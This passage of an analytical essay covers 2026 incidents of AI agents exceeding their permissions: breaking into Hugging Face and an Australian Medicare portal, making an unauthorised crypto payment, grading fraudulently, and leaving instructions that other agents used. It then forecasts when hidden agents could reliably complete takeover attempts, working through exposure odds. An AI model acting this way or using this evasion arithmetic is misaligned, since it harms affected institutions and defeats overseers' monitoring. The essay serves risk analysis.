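People noticed the problem in May and acted in early July, but they treated it as a fault in a service rather than a pattern in the agents' behaviour. OpenAI says its monitors of written reasoning, which were not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

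Once OpenAI recognised the problem, it stopped the tests, quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the break-in, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by the blogger thezvi that the company had paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks. A larger training run was still on hold in late August.

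The quarantine did not cover every model involved. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had also copied private test data from Hugging Face, and the UK AI Security Institute was testing that model a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI found that the safeguards used in ChatGPT could make a model over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tests. This is a reason to run a model with such safeguards instead of withdrawing it, but they leave the model's own tendencies largely unchanged.

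#### The cases OpenAI found later

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). They dated from January to 6 October, and most were from May or June. OpenAI usually took months to discover or disclose them. The four cases it added that week were all from June, and it had not known about three of them until August or September. In one, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. In another, which OpenAI rated critical, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission.

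OpenAI said it had since strengthened security, blocked live internet access during training and tests, and extended monitoring to all such runs. By then Astra, sold as GPT-6 Astra, had become its flagship model.

Most of these cases were discovered after the July alert, apparently because OpenAI went back through old records. Recognising one failure can therefore lead to the discovery of many earlier ones. But if one of the agents had been attempting something harmful, it would have had weeks or months to finish.

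#### The Australian Medicare portal

Emails released to the Australian parliament document one delay in unusual detail. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September.

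Its email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay in disclosure. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the breach might have affected three other government systems.

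#### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

AISI responded much faster to its own incident. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in one of its hacking tests took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, across 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but the person reviewing the code rejected it.

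Unusual network traffic set off an alert on the morning of 28 July. Within about an hour, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It also disabled its staff's access to the most capable models, but could not cut off anyone else's. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance.

Before the alert, one agent had left public messages and instructions for others working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used them, so ending one run would not have stopped the others from continuing its work. The agents ran for up to three days before AISI noticed, because its security team was watching general traffic and nobody was monitoring the test as it ran.

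#### Governments and regulators

Regulators have moved more slowly than the companies. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act since August. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the Hugging Face break-in and about an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

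Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, members of the US Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026). Two experts quoted by Common Dreams pointed out that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face incident. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had done so with OpenAI's consent.

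| | Delay | Response | Did the model stay in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face break-in** | About eight weeks from the first sighting to the alert, then two days to disclosure | OpenAI stopped the tests, paused some training and widened its monitoring | OpenAI quarantined the main model, but GPT-5.6 Sol stayed in use |
| **OpenAI's 19 published cases** | Months in most cases | OpenAI tightened security, internet access and monitoring | GPT-5.6 Sol did; unclear for the others |
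| **Medicare portal** | Up to 54 days until OpenAI recorded it, 83 until it told the agency, 92 until the prime minister's office knew | Australia set up a taskforce and a review | Unclear |
| **AISI's tests** | Up to three days before the alert, then about an hour to stop the runs | AISI cut its own access to the most capable models and began tightening its test controls | Not at AISI at first, but AISI could not stop others using the models |
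| **EU inquiries** | About three months from the July disclosures to news of the information requests, and nearly five to a possible formal investigation | The AI Office asked for information | Yes, as far as the EU was concerned, since it had not yet opened a formal investigation |

AISI took days to notice and recognise a problem, and OpenAI took weeks or months. Stopping the runs was faster. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of an alert, and OpenAI began stopping its tests on the day of the July alert. A misaligned agent that tried to hide might go undetected for even longer. However, nobody was watching many of these runs live, and both organisations have since said they are adding live monitoring.

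### Whether visible failures lead to lasting fixes

Some researchers think people can learn from failures like these in time to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues that even without a solution to alignment, developers can catch and correct misaligned models. The aftermath of the July break-in fits this view fairly well. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", delayed its own research at considerable cost and gave more computing power to monitoring. It now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

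Others think people are getting used to failure. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing internal use of a model and explaining why, but added, "We have become numb to all this." On this view, developers expect their models to be misaligned and respond only when the misalignment gets in the way of a planned release. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* raises the worry that OpenAI mistakes reducing the symptoms of misalignment for reducing misalignment itself.

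*V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* discusses a model that acted without asking the user first, which broke a requirement in OpenAI's written specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI's tests had missed this, and OpenAI did not mention the requirement in its public account of the cause. The post argues that in other safety-critical industries, this combination is a classic sign that the process for catching faults has failed.

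Unnoticed failures can also make later ones more likely. In the hospital data case, the AI grader marked some of the agent's answers correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, argues that when an automated grader misses cheating, it rewards the cheating, and training then makes it more common. In OpenAI's 6 October case, the misbehaving model was itself an automated grader, and it tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

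Frequent harmless incidents make a dangerous one harder to recognise. Suppose one incident in 50 comes from an agent with a lasting harmful aim, and reviewers classify 90 percent of each kind correctly. Out of 1,000 incidents, they would flag as dangerous 18 of the 20 that are, but also 98 of the 980 that are not. About five in six flags would be false. The public may also be sceptical. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the 2026 incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues.

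Training can also teach models to avoid monitors, so a fall in incidents would not settle which view is right. Developers could learn more by running a new kind of monitor on both old and new records. If the old monitor finds less misbehaviour in the new records but the new monitor finds as much as in the old ones, the models probably still misbehave as much as before, in ways the old monitor misses. So far, there is stronger evidence that companies have improved their security and monitoring than that their models have become less inclined to overstep.

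### Released weights and later models

Even a company that responds perfectly can withdraw only the copies of a model it controls. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and keep them, and the developer can't recall them. OpenAI could quarantine its research model because the weights were on its own machines. It expects that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities. If an agent running on a model with published weights were discovered, people could warn others, block its accounts and fix the security flaws it used, but they could not end the danger by switching off the model. The same limit applies to rogue replication.

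Withdrawing a model also does not stop its developer from training another with the same tendencies. Suppose four successive models each make one attempt, and people catch and replace every model that fails. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34 percent. If people learn enough from each failure to halve the next model's chance, the overall chance falls to 18 percent. If growing ability outweighs those lessons and doubles the chance each time, the overall chance rises to 91 percent.

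Catching the first model helps a lot if the lessons carry over to its successor, but much less if the successor fails in a different way or not at all. The later model might also have read public accounts of how people caught the earlier one, so reports that help other developers prepare could help the agent too. Getting caught is still a terminal failure for a misaligned agent that cares only about its own survival, but it may be only a setback for one that shares its goals with later models.

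### The first critical try

People may also get no second chance after some failures. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, argued that humanity has to solve alignment on the "first critical try". A company can repair an agent that has broken into a website, but nobody would be able to repair an AI that had taken over the world.

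Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, defines the first critical try more precisely as the point when AI systems first gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, people's safety depends on what the AI systems choose to do, because people could no longer stop them. Carlsmith adds that people may not know when they have reached that point, and that getting through it once does not make the next, more powerful system safe.

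He distinguishes four ways in which AI systems could have this advantage:

- One AI agent could take over without help from any other.
- Several agents could take over if they coordinated, and they are able to coordinate.
- Several agents would disempower humanity if they all sought power within a short period, even without coordinating.
- The same would happen even if they sought power over a longer period.

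Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single agent from having such an advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. Coordinated groups are harder to rule out, because people will probably need powerful AI agents to restrain other AI agents, and those agents might join forces. Uncoordinated attempts close together are even harder to prevent, since cutting off communication would not stop them. A war could tempt many agents to act at once, or one agent's attempt could prompt others to join in. If the attempts are further apart, people have more time to deal with each one.

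#### How much earlier failures teach

Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that being able to correct small mistakes does not make a whole project correctable. In 1982, engineers sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Their means of correcting errors had worked for years, but this error disabled it. An AI company that relies on AI graders to find misbehaviour runs a similar risk if the graders also misbehave.

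Yudkowsky's other main example is the Maginot Line, the forts France built along its borders after the First World War. France had learned from that war, and expected to have time to move troops if Germany came through the forests of the Ardennes. In 1940 German forces got through too quickly for that. France could survive losing many small fights, but once it had lost the war, it had no chance to rebuild the forts in the right place.

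Carlsmith accepts that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, but argues that people can learn from lesser failures, such as by catching an AI that tries to take over. People also sometimes get difficult things, such as the Moon landing, right the first time after practising in similar settings where mistakes do less harm. He mainly worries about whether people can learn enough about AI systems' motives in safer settings, particularly if the systems are working to prevent it.

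In the LessWrong discussion of *Irretrievability*, a commenter quoted Paul Christiano's view that people will learn a lot about alignment from trial and error. The commenter also quoted Sam Marks, who had argued that AI systems may begin to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give people some chances to improve their methods. Defenders of Yudkowsky answered that he had never denied this, and that the question was whether people would learn enough. Another participant concluded that the disagreement was about how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, and that historical analogies could not settle it.

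The incidents of 2026 partly support both sides. The agents' written reasoning was often candid, and people learned a good deal from it about why the agents had overstepped. But the agents were mostly trying to pass tests. A fix that teaches a model to stop when a task is impossible may do little to prevent a planned takeover by a later model.

### When each side has room for error

Having only one try does not in itself make failure likely. As another commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out, Germany also had only one try at invading through the Ardennes, and it worked. If an AI agent and the people trying to stop it each have to succeed the first time, at least one of them will fail, but we can't tell which from that alone.

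People can recover from more mistakes while no AI system, alone or with others, could take over. They can miss a breach for three months, as happened with Medicare, and still repair the damage. An agent can also continue after failures nobody notices, and after visible ones if people misread them, act too late or leave other copies running. But a single visible failure could end its attempt to cause a catastrophe if people respond well.

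But once AI systems are strong enough to win, a powerful group of agents could make many mistakes and still succeed, while people would have to prevent every serious attempt. The arithmetic that earlier applied to the agent would now apply to people. If they had a 95 percent chance of stopping each of 20 independent attempts, they would have only a 36 percent chance of stopping all 20. To raise that to 90 percent, they would need about a 99.5 percent chance of stopping each one.

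In between, much depends on how quickly people respond. Carlsmith imagines one agent escaping in one country and a second escaping later in another, with neither knowing of the other. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have regained full control before the second begins, but if they are only days apart, people have to deal with both at once. OpenAI may have taken 54 days to record the Medicare breach, which suggests that a gap of a month would not always be enough. After the alert, AISI's staff took less than an hour to notice and stop their runs. People who noticed an escape that quickly could cope with escapes much closer together.

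## How the reliability assumption moves forecast dates

How soon an AI agent could complete a month-long attempt depends on how often it has to succeed. A forecaster who keeps the length of the task fixed but asks for a higher success rate has to wait until the 50 percent horizon exceeds the task by the size of the reliability gap. That takes

extra time = doubling time × log2(reliability gap)

A fivefold gap between the time horizons at 50 and 80 percent success is about 2.3 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 5). Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 therefore adds about eight months to a forecast if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimate, and about 16 months if it doubles every seven, METR's figure for the longer trend. The gap at 99 percent depends on which curve one assumes.

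| Required success rate | Reliability gap | Extra time if horizons double every 3.6 months | Extra time if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 99%, constant hazard rate | 69 | 22 months | 43 months |
| 99%, log-logistic curve | 207 | 28 months | 54 months |
| 99%, Weibull curve with k = 0.6 | 1,160 | 37 months | 71 months |

Raising the required reliability from 99 to 99.9 percent delays the forecast date by another 12 months at the faster pace if the hazard rate is constant, and by 20 months under the Weibull curve.

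The dates below are for a task of 167 working hours, which METR counts as one month. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* reports that METR has suggested one month as the horizon at which AI might do catastrophic harm to society, and tens of hours as the horizon for automating much of AI research. The essay is sceptical of such extrapolations, partly because a time horizon does not obviously describe what made Isaac Newton or James Watt unusually productive. Choosing a different task length would shift every date by the same amount. The table assumes that the best 50 percent horizon was 40 hours on 20 November 2026 and that growth stays exponential.

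| Required success rate on a month-long task | Horizons double every 3.6 months | Horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| 80% | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| 99% | May 2029 to July 2030 | August 2031 to January 2034 |

The choice between the two doubling times moves the date by seven months at 50 percent success and by 28 to 42 months at 99 percent, which takes more doublings to reach. In its January note, METR still stood by an extrapolation of the long-run trend in which agents reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent success in 2030. Faster growth has since moved that date earlier by roughly as much as requiring 99 percent success would delay it.

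### If the gap changes over time

The conversion works only if horizons at high success rates grow as fast as the 50 percent horizon. If the 50 percent horizon is 69 times the 99 percent horizon, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50 percent has a 99 percent horizon of about 35 minutes. That horizon must double 8.2 times to reach a month. If each doubling took five months instead of 3.6, this would take 41 months instead of 29.

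There is very little evidence on whether the two keep pace. OpenAI's internal success rates implied a doubling time of almost two years for the 80 percent horizon, but changing one of those rates by the small amount considered earlier would cut the doubling time to about six months.

High-reliability horizons could also grow faster than the 50 percent horizon for a while. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that is 99 percent reliable on two-minute tasks may need only a small improvement to be 99 percent reliable on half-hour ones. Under the formula, that fifteenfold increase would take 14 months even at the faster pace. A model with a 40-hour horizon at 50 percent has a 99 percent horizon between 2 and 35 minutes, depending on the curve, so the best models may be passing through this range now.

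### When the agent can try again

All the dates so far assume that the agent gets one try. If most of its failures are quiet, it can start an attempt while it is still quite unreliable. Call the share of failures that expose the agent and end the attempt g, and assume that it can repeat the task after any other failure. Then v, the chance of exposure on each try, is g × (1 − s), and the earlier formula for eventual success, x = s/(s + v), becomes a statement about odds:

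x/(1 − x) = (1/g) × s/(1 − s)

If one failure in ten exposes the agent, its odds of eventual success are ten times its odds on a single try. An agent with a 50 percent chance of success on each try would then have a 91 percent chance of eventually succeeding. For an even chance of eventually succeeding, it would need only a 9 percent chance on each try.

METR's log-logistic curve converts these odds into dates. The table assumes a fivefold gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons and a doubling time of 3.6 months. It counts from when the 50 percent horizon equals the task's length.

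| Share of failures that expose the agent | For a 50% chance of eventual success | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | The same date | 13 months later | 28 months later |
| One in ten | 14 months earlier | About the same date | 14 months later |
| One in a hundred | 28 months earlier | 15 months earlier | About the same date |

With a seven-month doubling time, all these shifts are nearly twice as long.

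A forecaster who uses the 50 percent horizon because METR publishes it may therefore predict a date that is more than a year too early or too late, depending on how people respond to failures. In 2026 people often took weeks or months to recognise what agents had done, which suggests that g could be well below 1. But those agents were not trying to hide, and nobody has measured g for an agent that was.

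The earlier dates are less certain. An agent that needs a 90 percent chance of eventual success and exposes itself in one failure out of a hundred has to succeed on only 8 percent of its tries, and there is little data on the task length at which a model's success rate falls that low. Its date would move 11 months earlier under the Weibull curve, instead of 15, and seven months earlier under a constant hazard rate. The agent would also need about 11 tries on average, each as long as the whole task. As with the impossible obstacles discussed earlier, its chance of eventual success would be much lower if it could never do some of these tasks.

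A small risk of exposure that greater skill does not reduce has the opposite effect. Suppose every hour of the month-long task carries a 0.2 percent chance that someone spots the agent and ends the attempt. The agent would stay hidden to the end 72 percent of the time. To have an even chance of finishing unseen on a single try, it would have to be able to complete the task 70 percent of the time, a level it would reach five months after the 50 percent date. A 70 percent chance of finishing unseen would come 23 months after that date. A 90 percent chance would be impossible at any time horizon unless the hourly risk fell below about 0.06 percent, so its date would depend almost entirely on progress in stealth.

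The first attempt could also come long before the first success. An agent that has one try and knows its chances accurately would make its attempt about 18 months before the 50 percent date if it breaks even at a 5 percent chance of success, or eight months after that date if it breaks even at 80 percent.

### A risk assessment that used the 50 percent horizon

In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used time horizons to assess whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within six months, through either a tenfold speed-up of AI research or rogue replication. It measured a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

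To project this forward, METR repeatedly resampled its data and estimated both the model's horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's horizons from each sample. It moved the starting point back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using a similarly capable model internally before the release. It took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for each future date as the upper bound, which reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most reasonable variations of the method would give results below 20 hours, which it still considered too low for either danger.

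According to METR, agents with a 20-hour horizon at 50 percent reliability would probably still fail more than half the time at tasks such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it, or setting up a service for running language models that keeps working when hardware fails. METR expected the horizon at 80 percent reliability to be about a quarter as long, so these agents would also fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks such as building an expert AI for an unfamiliar board game.

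The gap between 13 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours is only 0.58 of a doubling, or two months at the recent pace and four at the older one. Much more of the reassurance came from METR's argument that an agent would need to be far more reliable to evade police and fraud-prevention teams, and that agents do worse in messy real conditions than in tests. If rogue replication needed an 80 percent success rate, METR's fourfold gap would add seven to 14 months. If it needed 99 percent, an agent at METR's upper bound would have a usable horizon of between 42 seconds and 12 minutes. METR's conclusion looks reasonable on either assumption, but METR named no success rate, so nobody can work out from the evaluation when the conclusion would stop holding.

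The tests could also barely measure the horizons that METR was projecting. METR constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task, and that agent's horizon was only about ten hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without tasks that seemed faulty. METR also warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend, and that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

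#### What later measurements can show

In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. This exceeded the bound for April a month early, but the bound applied only to OpenAI's models, so Anthropic's result does not contradict it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was well under the bound, with a horizon of 394 minutes, or about six and a half hours, in figures used by the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*.

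The two numbers also come from different measurements. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 percent, from 138 to 214 minutes, but its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by only 11 percent. If the bound had also risen by 55 percent, it would have been almost 21 hours. The confidence interval for Mythos Preview, from 8.5 to 55 hours, also includes values below the original bound.

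The comparison shows that a bound on one company's models doesn't necessarily hold for other companies' models, but it can't show that METR's method failed. A forecast of the first dangerous agent anywhere should start from the best model at any company, including models the public cannot use, and allow for a different company taking the lead.

METR's later assessments relied less on the horizon. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

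When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on the trends in its Frontier Risk Report and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. This kind of judgment can include evidence that a time horizon misses, such as poor research decisions. But "reliably" has no numerical definition, so outsiders cannot tell how far a model is from meeting the standard or how many more months of progress it would need.

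### Success rates in published timelines

The best-known public forecasts specify a success rate, but readers have sometimes overlooked it. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, plots horizons at 80 percent success. A commenter on tdo's post about GPT-5 read the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve as reaching four hours by the end of 2025, and thought GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against it.

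The year's last models supported the objection, but only when measured at the 80 percent success rate used for the curve in *AI 2027*. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which would have made the scenario look on schedule to anyone who compared it with the curve. METR's 80 percent figure, apparently for the same model, was 42 minutes. That is two and a half doublings below the curve, or about ten months behind at a four-month doubling time. Naam finds a much bigger difference for everyday work, where the scenario's 80 percent horizon is 111 times as long as the one inside OpenAI.

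In early 2026, *AGI Progress Journal* compared a 50 percent horizon with the scenario. Using METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, 14.5 hours, it calculated that agents would reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone of at least 60 hours in July 2026, eight months ahead of schedule. If the milestone requires 80 percent success, a fivefold gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons adds 2.3 doublings. At the newsletter's estimate of 77 days per doubling, those would take about six months and remove most of the lead. METR later lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 to 12 hours, and according to Faisal, the best horizon in November was still only about a working week.

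The AI Futures Model, the same group's later forecasting tool, also uses 80 percent reliability. It predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) described how their forecasts had changed since January. Kokotajlo lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, mainly because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. With these and other changes, his median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

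The required success rate affects the forecast date at least as much as the choice between a one-year and a three-year task length. At a constant doubling time of four months, cutting the required length from three years to one would bring the date forward by about six months. Keeping the length the same and lowering the success rate from 80 to 50 percent would bring it forward by about nine months, while raising the rate to 99 percent would delay it by 18 to 30 months. The effect would probably be smaller in the actual model, which allows growth to speed up.

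In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) called this use of time horizons serviceable but said it had huge weaknesses. It was unclear which horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The update added two other methods, one of which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. In Kokotajlo's version, AI made programmers twice as fast in August, the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder arrives when the speed-up reaches 20. The speed-up minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings and gives May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the forecasters.

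The speed-up method doesn't require an assumed success rate, because its measurements already reflect unreliability. Programmers save less time with an agent when they have to fix its mistakes. The method is therefore a better guide to the automation of programming but a worse one to a secret attempt, where no programmer would fix the agent's mistakes. AI could make programmers 20 times as fast and still err too often to get through a hundred monitored actions without a visible mistake.

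The group's November forecast relies even less on time horizons. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their biggest reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Their simpler methods extrapolate the models' judgment about research, employees' reports of how much faster they work, and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, and none of these methods includes a success rate that a reader could change from 80 to 99 percent.

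If AI-driven research halved the doubling time from 3.6 months to 1.8, the wait between 50 and 99 percent success would also halve, to between 11 and 18 months. People would then have less time between the first agents that could complete a dangerous task occasionally and the first that could do it almost every time.

Other forecasters have used 50 percent reliability. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought that models might reach an eight-hour horizon at 50 percent reliability by August 2025, and took their failure to do so as a sign that progress was only somewhat faster than before. The 50 percent figure is sensible for tracking progress, but it causes problems when someone uses the resulting date in an argument about an attempt that must not visibly fail.

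### If growth is faster than exponential

The doubling time itself may shrink. METR's January note mentions the argument that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. Cotra suggests this could happen because a month-long software project is easier to split into pieces than an hour-long one, so agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to divide up the work and make steady progress on projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't work fully, because large projects are hard to divide cleanly and people benefit from understanding the whole.

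To see how much this matters, let each doubling take r times as long as the one before. If the first takes D months, then n doublings take

D × (1 − r^n)/(1 − r)

The table shows how long it would take to get from a 40-hour horizon to the month-long task, assuming the first doubling takes 3.6 months and the reliability gap stays the same.

| Each doubling takes | Time until 50% success | Time until 99% success |
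|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 7 months | 21 to 26 months |
| The same time | 7 months | 29 to 44 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 8 months | 42 to 80 months |

The 50 percent date hardly moves, because it is only two doublings away, but the 99 percent date moves by years. In the first row, all further doublings take 36 months in total, after which the horizon would be infinite at every success rate. No real agent could reach an infinite horizon, but the formula shows why a small change in the assumed acceleration can move a forecast date more than a large change in the required reliability. According to METR's January note, the parameter for acceleration in the AI Futures Model can move the arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

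The test results don't show which assumption is right. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's data and found that they matched it about equally well. One of them levels off and almost never reaches a one-month horizon. The table below gives the average dates on which the other three reach it. The last two columns use Moss's distinction, described earlier, between a task of average difficulty and one picked at random.

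| Growth curve | 50% success | 80% success on a task of average difficulty | 80% success on a random task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | February 2029 | October 2030 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 |
| Power law (accelerating) | January 2028 | April 2028 | June 2029 |

Raising the required success rate on a random task from 50 to 80 percent delays the forecast date by 25 months under exponential growth, but by 14 or 17 months under the accelerating curves. Moss wrote that the choice between the two kinds of 80 percent success changes timelines by no more than about a year. That is roughly true of the accelerating curves, but under exponential growth the difference is 20 months.

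A METR researcher commented that if Moss included models back to GPT-2, the accelerating curves would probably fit badly, except for a power law very close to exponential. Moss added the older models and found that all four curves still fitted about equally well, though none matched a visible bend in the trend around 2024.

### How robust the trend is

The time horizons measured in November 2026 are longer than in Moss's exponential forecast. A one-month horizon is two doublings from 40 hours. At the 4.3-month doubling time in Moss's exponential fit, agents would reach it in August 2027 instead of September 2028.

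Changing the starting level shifts all the forecast dates by the same amount, and an error in that level usually shifts them by only a few months. In March, Cotra guessed that the longest AI time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. If it was 40 hours in November, the difference is 1.3 doublings, or less than five months at the recent pace.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis from November 2026 allows a similar comparison. The possible 2.3-fold error in every horizon would shift forecast dates by four months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and by eight months if it is seven. A 10 percent change in the doubling time, which is larger than any the reanalysis found across its variations, would shift the forecast date for 99 percent reliability on the month-long task by three or four months. Switching between a constant hazard rate and the Weibull curve shifts that date by 15 months.

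Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans has little effect on the estimated doubling time, but the choice of models and tasks can change it substantially. With its larger set of tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Over the 8 to 12 doublings that separate a 40-hour horizon from 99 percent success on a month-long task, this difference adds up to between 11 and 17 months. The older task set gave a doubling time of 165 days for models released since 2023. The new set gave a shorter one because it lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised those for recent models.

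Errors in the human times may also exaggerate the reliability gap. Some of the longest recorded task times are probably too high by chance, which makes the best models' 50 percent horizons look too long. METR's March note estimated very roughly that removing this noise would lower those horizons by 30 percent and raise 80 percent horizons by 20 percent. A fivefold gap would then shrink to about threefold, and the wait for 80 percent success would fall from eight months to between five and six.

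ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might change the doubling time itself. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, its human completion times for those tasks are too short relative to the others. Correcting this would lengthen the newest models' horizons most, so the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. The test requires data on individual people's attempts, which ErnestScribbler has asked METR to provide.
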